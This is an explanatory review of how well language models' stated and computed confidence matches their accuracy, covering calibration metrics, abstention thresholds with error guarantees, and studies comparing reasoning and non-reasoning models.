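# Does longer reasoning make language models better calibrated, and how can models and judges abstain at a guaranteed error rate?

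## What do calibration, confidence and abstention mean?

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. The model may write this number in its response, or someone may compute it from the model's outputs or internal state. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, if a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

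The main practical use of confidence is to decide which answers to rely on. A user can accept answers that score above some threshold and pass the rest to a person or a stronger system, so the model abstains on the hard cases. If the threshold is chosen carefully, it can come with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The guarantee can hold even when the confidence score is poor, but the model may then have to abstain on nearly everything. It therefore matters how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and whether long reasoning before the answer improves this.

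### Chains of thought, reasoning models and judges

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Most current models will write one on request. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought by default; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training method, which is reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting chains also differ from those of other models in their "slow thinking" (exploring alternatives, verifying answers and backtracking) and in their use of hedges such as "maybe", which other models rarely write.

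A judge is a language model that rates, compares or checks the outputs of models. A developer might use one to pick the better of two replies, or to flag replies with factual errors. The judge's verdict is also an answer that can be right or wrong, usually determined by comparing it with human annotators' decisions, so everything below about confidence and abstention applies to verdicts too. Judges are often overconfident in their verdicts.

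### Where a confidence score comes from

The most direct source is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, combine these probabilities with a geometric mean, so that the score does not depend on the answer's length. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

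Damani and colleagues use the ordinary average instead. They also found that in reasoning models, the tokens that repeat the answer at the end get a high probability even when the answer is wrong, because the model has typically already committed to that answer in its chain of thought.

Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed the token score for the same answers in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

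Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model states in words or numbers. For example, Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". This takes little extra compute and works with commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access, but models tend to be overconfident. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time if the prompt simply asks for a percentage. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability, the model gave nearly the same number for a correct answer as for a plausible wrong one.

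Some methods combine the two. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the confidence digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gives each one just before it writes its answer for confidence. If the probability is split between 6 and 9, the score falls between them, whereas the written digit alone would hide the split.

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If 7 of 10 samples give the same answer, that answer's confidence is 0.7. The compute required grows with the number of samples, which is a drawback when each sample includes a long chain of thought. Free-form answers also need a rule for when two count as the same.

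Finally, one can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states (the numbers inside the network while it processes text) and predicts whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues use a linear probe on the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden values and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that hidden states can carry signals of truth that the written text does not express. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports such a gap in the small models with near-constant stated confidence. Probes gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one roughly 60 to 80% of the time, while stated confidence on the same questions was near the 50% expected by chance. But a probe requires labelled examples and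 access to the model's internals, and each new model needs a new probe.

These scores can estimate slightly different things. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish the chance that a particular answer is right from the chance that the model solves the question on a fresh attempt. Agreement among samples seems closer to an estimate of the second. The first is the relevant one for abstention, because the user must decide whether to trust a particular answer.

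### Measuring the quality of confidence

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. Let $c_i$ be its confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

With finite data there are too few answers at each exact value of $p$ to check this. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets around the problem by sorting answers into bins, often ten bins of equal width. It then takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

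$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best score on this measure is zero. Guo and colleagues used it to show that deep image classifiers of the time had become overconfident, even though they were more accurate than the networks of the 1990s.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

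$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to try to settle an old dispute over how to grade forecasts. Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probability, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

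$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

These measures can diverge widely. In Kim and Kang's experiment, computing the token score with the original prompt instead of the bare question barely changed its average ECE (0.309 against 0.308) but raised its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. Verbalized confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than the token score's with the bare question but lower than its AUROC with the original prompt. A claim that one kind of confidence is better therefore means little unless it specifies the metric and the prompt.

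The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. Yoon and colleagues count that as a strength, since ECE measures only calibration and AUROC only ranking. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider it a flaw for evaluating abstention, because a change in calibration can change the score even when the ranking stays the same. On abstention, Traub and colleagues seem to have the better argument, as the two-model example below shows.

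### Selective prediction

In selective prediction a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases that it answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]$$

There are two ways to count the errors that remain when a model can abstain. The selective error rate is the share of given answers that are wrong. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) uses this name, while several papers call it the false discovery rate. The overall wrong-answer rate is the share of all cases, including abstentions, that the model answers wrongly. Traub and colleagues call this "generalized risk".

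$$\text{selective error rate} = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]} \qquad \text{overall wrong-answer rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]$$

The overall wrong-answer rate equals the selective error rate times coverage, so the two can differ widely when coverage is low. A model that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 of them wrong has an overall wrong-answer rate of 5% but a selective error rate of 50%. Someone who has received an answer cares about the selective error rate. The overall rate suits an operator who wants to know how many errors the whole system lets through, but a model can always keep it low by abstaining more.

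The "reject option", which lets a classifier abstain, dates from the 1950s. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, name two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, as among the earliest. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rule for rejection in pattern recognition. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, explain that abstaining is given a penalty, and the classifier abstains whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for abstaining, an answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the model should answer only when $p$ is above 0.9.

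Chow's rule assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, so it needs good calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when those probabilities contain errors. The rule also requires someone to specify how bad abstaining is compared with making an error, and often nobody can. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where someone would have to decide how bad a handover is compared with a crash.

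The alternative is to fix the highest acceptable selective error rate and then answer as many cases as possible. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed a general theory of this trade-off between risk and coverage, and adopted the term "selective classification" for the field. They focused on the extreme case of a classifier that must never err on the cases it accepts. If the learner chooses among finitely many candidate rules, and one of them is perfect, it can still answer a guaranteed share of cases. With infinitely many candidates, this guarantee does not hold in general. Even with simple linear classifiers, the learner must reject every case under some data distributions.

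Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep networks. They take a trained classifier and any confidence score, and use labelled examples to find a suitable threshold. The score only has to rank the answers and need not be a true probability, but how well it ranks them matters a lot in practice. On the image collection ImageNet, at 60% coverage, using the network's highest output value as the score left a 10% error rate among the accepted images. The error rate was more than 20% with a score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network.

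Papers in this area often use "calibration" in a second sense. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "threshold calibration" to mean choosing the cutoff from labelled data, which can be done even with a badly calibrated score. From here on, "calibration" means only agreement between confidence and accuracy, and choosing the cutoff is called "setting the threshold". The one exception is the term "calibration set", which means the labelled examples, held out from training, that are used to set the threshold.

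### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A states 80% confidence in every answer. Model B states 99% confidence in each right answer and 95% in each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | about 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | about 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lowest selective error rate | 20% | 0%, at 80% coverage |

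Model A has an ECE of zero because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, which equals its accuracy. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

Model B is badly overconfident. If each of its two confidence values has its own bin, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198. With ten equal-width bins, both values fall in the top bin, and the ECE is the gap between the average confidence of 0.982 and the accuracy of 0.8, which is 0.182. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.181.

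A scores better than B on both ECE and Brier score, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. A threshold at or below 80% accepts all 100 of A's answers, including the 20 wrong ones, and a higher threshold accepts none. For B, a threshold of 97% accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones.

B's advantage depends on setting the threshold with labelled data. Under Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.1 for each abstention, both of B's confidence values are above the 0.9 threshold, so B answers everything and its errors give a total penalty of 20. A abstains on everything, for a total of 10. With the threshold at 97%, B's total would be 2. Calibration therefore matters to a user who has no labelled examples and must take the confidence values at face value.

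B's defect is also easier to repair. A rule fitted to labelled data could map 99% to 100% and 95% to 0%, which would make B perfectly calibrated without changing the order of its answers. No remapping can help A, because all its answers would still share a single value. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows more generally that recalibration cannot bring a selective classifier any closer to the ideal one if it preserves the order of the scores. In experiments reported in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling, a popular one-parameter correction, improved calibration but not ranking.

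AUROC can also be high when a model is very confident in a few wrong answers. Suppose B gave one of its 20 wrong answers a confidence of 100%. Its AUROC would fall only to 0.95, but every threshold that accepted any answers would accept that error, so the lowest possible selective error rate would be 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. For a user with a very strict error limit, a few mistakes ranked at the top can matter more than the order of all the answers below them.

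Real scores can look much like those of A and B. Damani and colleagues trained a reasoning model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and it answered 63% correctly. They then compared several ways of scoring confidence in its answers. A linear probe had an ECE of 0.10, a Brier score of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.55. Stating 63% every time would give a Brier score of 0.23, so the probe was hardly more informative than model A. The average probability of the answer's tokens had a much worse ECE and Brier score, both 0.36, but a higher AUROC of 0.72. It is therefore probably the better tool for abstaining, even though the probe has the better ECE.

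## Are models that reason at length better calibrated than models that do not?

In most published comparisons, models that reason at length are better calibrated than models that do not. The advantage can disappear on hard factual questions, and part of it arises because reasoning models get more answers right.

### Comparing models from the same family

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with non-reasoning models from the same families. For example, they compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen2.5 model on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary chat version, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Qwen3-32B is a single model that can run with its thinking mode on or off.

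The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four are the maths and non-maths parts of two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each model had to solve the question step by step, assess its confidence in the answer, and then pick one of ten confidence levels. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence unprompted, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their chains of thought to make them do it.

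On TriviaQA the reasoning version had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC in every family:

| Non-reasoning → reasoning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.711 → 0.768 | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 |

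Yoon and colleagues report that, across six models and six datasets, the reasoning model was better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 settings. In the other three, all on multiple-choice questions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. The researchers attributed this to the answer options. Non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the closest one. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage. The difference in confidence is still useful for abstaining, though it would not carry over to questions without options.

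The count of 33 is probably slightly too high. The paper's appendix also gives ECE for the multiple-choice exams, and on the MMLU-Pro maths questions R1-Distill-Qwen did worse than its counterpart (0.105 against 0.094). In the main results, the figures for Qwen3 with thinking on match those for QwQ, a different reasoning model, to three decimal places on all six datasets, so one set was presumably copied by mistake. Qwen3 was still better calibrated with thinking in a separate run where models expressed confidence only in words, with an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.079 against 0.169 without thinking.

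### Better calibration, or just more right answers?

Higher accuracy alone can lower ECE. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right, so its ECE is 0.40. If training raises its accuracy to 70% and it still states 90% every time, its ECE falls to 0.20. But its confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC stays at 0.5.

Yoon and colleagues included factual questions because step-by-step reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact. The two models in a pair therefore have similar accuracy, and a difference in calibration must come from something else. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

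The reasoning models also used more of the confidence scale. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely, and its confidence levels above 60% were close to its actual accuracy. Its confidence still rarely fell below 55%, which helps explain why its ECE was much worse on the harder NonambigQA (0.195).

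Accuracy has a much larger effect on hard maths. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with two types of reasoning model. One type is distilled, meaning it is trained on chains of thought written by a stronger model. The other is trained with reinforcement learning. Two of the reinforcement-learned models, DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B, started from distilled models in the study, so comparing them with those models shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning. The table gives the ECE of the larger models on AIME (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and two factual benchmarks.

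| | AIME | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat model) | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B (distilled, then reinforcement learning) | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat model) | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

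Distillation cut Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.240, but it also raised accuracy from 10% to 66%. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was about 85% for Qwen2.5-32B and 90% for the distilled model, so the ECE fell because accuracy rose, not because the model became less confident. The same calculation gives about 80% for DeepSeek-V3 and 82% for DeepSeek-R1.

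Confidence did improve at separating right answers from wrong ones, however. AUROC on AIME rose from 0.695 to 0.813 with distillation, and was 0.942 for DeepSeek-R1 against 0.798 for DeepSeek-V3. Skywork-OR1 is probably the best evidence that calibration can improve without a gain in accuracy. It was less accurate on AIME than the distilled model it came from (51% against 66%), yet it had a lower ECE and a much higher AUROC (0.928). Its implied average confidence was about 70%. Its reinforcement learning was on maths, but its ECE also fell on the science questions.

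Relative to chance, the distilled model's confidence was better at picking out wrong answers on AIME than the undistilled model's. Zeng and colleagues suggest that distillation makes wrong answers harder to pick out, because the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers fell from 0.959 to 0.753. But a random score gets an area about equal to the share of answers that are wrong, and that share fell from 0.90 to 0.34.

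### Where reasoning models did not do better

On SimpleQA and FreshQA, which test factual knowledge, the smaller distilled models were worse calibrated than the chat models. Reinforcement learning reversed most of this decline at 32 billion parameters but only a little of it at 14 billion. DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the distilled models, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on both tests.

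Zeng and colleagues left out questions that a model declined to answer, which could have made the chat models look better calibrated than they were. Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions across the two benchmarks, while its distilled version declined only 76. But on the questions that all the 32-billion-parameter models attempted, the distilled model was still worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.640 against 0.591. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones got fewer than 4% right and had an ECE of around 0.7. OpenAI's o1 seems to have been an exception, as Zeng and colleagues cite earlier results in which it was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and declined more of them.

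These results seem to conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues, because both groups compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on factual questions and reached opposite conclusions. One likely reason is that the questions differed in difficulty. The distilled model got 73% of TriviaQA right but only 7% of SimpleQA, and a model whose confidence seldom falls below 55% can't be well calibrated on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

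The other likely reason is the format in which models stated their confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, whereas Yoon and colleagues offered ten labelled levels. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead, calibration got worse for most models and the reasoning models lost much of their advantage. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.380 against 0.374 for its non-reasoning counterpart, and GLM-Z1 had 0.306 against 0.217. AUROC was still higher for the reasoning model in all four families on both factual datasets, often by more than with the ten levels. So the advantage in ranking, which is useful for abstention, was less sensitive to this change than the advantage in ECE.

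The ranking advantage does not appear in every test, though. When Yoon and colleagues sampled R1-Distill-Qwen's text at random, as its makers recommend, instead of always taking the most likely token, its AUROC on TriviaQA was marginally below its counterpart's (0.767 against 0.769). In Zeng and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, neither distillation nor reinforcement learning much improved the AUROC of the smaller models, which stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

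### What in the chain of thought makes the difference?

Yoon and colleagues argue that the gains come from slow thinking (the exploring, checking and backtracking that reasoning models do). To test this, they cut each chain of thought at every tenth of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model give its answer and confidence at each point. They used the factual questions, where accuracy changes little as the chain gets longer. Reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily over the chain. Non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

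They also edited the reasoning chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence again after reading the edited version. In one condition, they cut the part where the model assesses its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 deleted alternatives and backtracking and kept only the steps that led directly to the final answer. Accuracy on TriviaQA was between 72% and 73% in all these conditions.

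| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

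Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE the most. On TriviaQA, this left the model slightly worse calibrated than with no chain of thought. Removing the explicit confidence assessment made little difference, so reasoning about the question seems to matter more than reasoning about confidence in the answer.

Without hedges, the model became overconfident and its ECE more than doubled on TriviaQA, but its AUROC rose. It almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Hedges therefore helped lower confidence to the right level but made it slightly less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A user who sets a confidence threshold on labelled data would be better off with the hedge-free version, despite its worse ECE.

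The experiment shows that the model's stated confidence depends on the doubts written in its chain. It is weaker evidence that backtracking makes the model better at detecting its own errors, because the edits leave only the support for the conclusion, and any reader would probably find such a one-sided argument more convincing.

If slow thinking itself improves calibration, it should also help non-reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompts of three such models, and every model improved on ECE, Brier score and AUROC on both factual datasets. GLM-4 improved most, and its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. However, the baseline used a two-step prompt that worked badly for GLM-4. Its ECE was already 0.084 with the single prompt used in the main experiment, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about half as large.

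Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models think longer by adding "Wait," to the end of the chain of thought, but this did not reliably improve calibration. They conclude that the quality of slow thinking probably matters more than the quantity. They also found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with model size.

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) suggests, more specifically, that a model can tell how sure it is only by generating possible answers in its chain of thought and seeing how much they disagree, much as someone outside the model can do by sampling it repeatedly. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 270 questions without reasoning, its verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

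With 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on the 126 fact-retrieval questions barely changed (51% to 53%), but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. That was close to the 0.89 from semantic entropy, which here sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning and measured how spread out they were. Podolak and Verma then gave only the chain of thought to a separate model and had it predict the final answer and confidence. Its predictions separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the original model's own confidence did.

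This fits the idea that stated confidence largely summarizes the alternatives in the chain. Podolak and Verma also infer that the model has no hidden information about its own uncertainty. That seems too strong, since probes on other models have found such information in hidden states even when stated confidence was useless, so a model may have the information without being able to put it into words. The starting point is also unusually low, because a model trained to reason is poorly suited to answering at once. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen with no chain of thought had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.769 for its ordinary chat counterpart.

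Both sets of experiments on the content of the chain used this one distilled model. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study of what reasoning models write in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They collected 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including models that take images, and had GPT-4o mark which of nine behaviours each trace contained. They then compared accuracy in traces with and without each behaviour.

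Reasoning models showed three behaviours far more often than ordinary models: correcting themselves (in roughly 21 to 55% of traces, compared with 3 to 15%), considering alternatives (22 to 52%, compared with 4 to 18%) and expressing uncertainty (25 to 85%, compared with 4 to 28%). But these behaviours were only weakly related to accuracy. In the text-only models, accuracy was 12 points higher in traces with self-correction, 1 point higher in traces that considered alternatives and 14 points lower in traces that expressed uncertainty. One of the strongest predictors of accuracy was what the paper calls "confidence calibration", meaning that the certainty expressed in a trace fits the strength of its reasoning. Accuracy was 99.6% in traces with it and 20.0% in traces without it, but reasoning models showed it no more often than ordinary models.

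That gap of 80 points is almost certainly inflated. GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled the traces, which made it easy to call a confident trace overconfident if it ended in a mistake. To rule out differences in question difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues also sampled eight traces per question on 250 maths problems. In this test, the reasoning model's traces were 27 points more accurate when they contained self-correction, but expressions of uncertainty were not associated with accuracy.

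These results are consistent with the finding that hedging and backtracking help calibration. A behaviour that accompanies wrong answers can improve calibration if the model lowers its confidence when the behaviour occurs. However, the comparison within questions suggests that hedges may show that a question is hard without showing which attempts at it have failed.

The length of the chain carries similar information. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer chains had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. ECE was roughly flat for chains of up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly in the smaller models. In DeepSeek-R1, confidence dropped more sharply on long chains and ECE stayed lower. Models write more when a question is hard, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty requires giving one model different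 thinking budgets on the same questions.

### How well calibrated are frontier models?

Benchmarks of frontier models usually lack a non-reasoning counterpart, so they show how well calibrated the models are but not how much of that is due to reasoning. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test because it includes GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. It tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

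The last column below gives the Brier score each model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If a model's actual score is lower, its confidence carries information about individual answers.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
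| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' stated confidence is much more informative than a constant would be. Gemini 2.5 Pro does no better than a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does far worse, although it is one of the newer models. The evidence is thin for ffrench-Constant and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning effort predicts calibration. GPT-5 improved by 0.024 from low to standard effort, but the standard deviation across three runs at low effort was 0.016, and it did not improve from standard to high. The mix of questions may also make the task easier than it looks, because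 a model gains a lot just by stating 25% on the unknowable questions and a high number on the calculations.

Results are much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark reports root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but gives large gaps more weight. When the benchmark came out in early 2025, models typically had accuracy below 10% and errors above 80 points. In late November 2026, the top entry had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. Much of that improvement could be due to higher accuracy alone, since an error of 39 is compatible with an average confidence of up to 94%. The second entry was better calibrated, with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, so its average confidence can't have been above about 67%. The third had almost the same accuracy as the second but an error of 51.

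In Scale's figures for February 2026, as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a calibration error of 46 points, but its ECE on ConfidenceBench was only 0.069, or about 7 points. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain this gap. The selection of questions is a likelier cause. The organisers considered exact-answer questions only if several frontier models had got them wrong, and even a well-calibrated model will look overconfident on questions selected for its mistakes. Later models probably share many of those mistakes. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, including around 30% of those to the text-only chemistry and biology questions, as suggested by a FutureHouse investigation described in the same article.

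Models are also overconfident on questions chosen in other ways. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

For some of the newer models, the available figures measure a related skill, estimating the probability of events. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which the true probability of each outcome is known exactly, such as the chance that a company described in a short memo will default. Each of 16 models received 25 labelled examples per case, and the benchmark measured how far the models' stated probabilities were from the true ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in a simulation of peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 in simulations of credit risk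 and of covert messages between AI agents. A model could do well on this test and still misjudge whether its own answers are correct, because the probabilities are about events in the simulated world.

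## Does more thinking time make one model's confidence more accurate?

Giving a model more time to think does not reliably make its confidence more accurate. Longer thinking tends to raise confidence whether or not it leads to more right answers, so ECE usually falls on problems the model can solve by working through them but can rise on obscure factual questions, where thinking helps little. There is much less evidence on whether longer thinking helps confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

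Several groups have tested this by giving one model the same questions with different thinking budgets, which separates the effect of longer thinking from that of harder questions.

### Guessing how confident experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) conclude in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that longer thinking makes calibration worse. They took 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. To measure overconfidence, they converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average guess with the average IPCC label.

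Overconfidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at a budget of 384 tokens. In a second task, the model classified how strong the evidence is that substances and other exposures cause cancer, and its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With only 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about ±5.6 points, and the initial gain is only ten more correct answers. Picking the highest and lowest results from many budgets also exaggerates the difference between them. The increase in overconfidence is more convincing because it appeared in both tasks.

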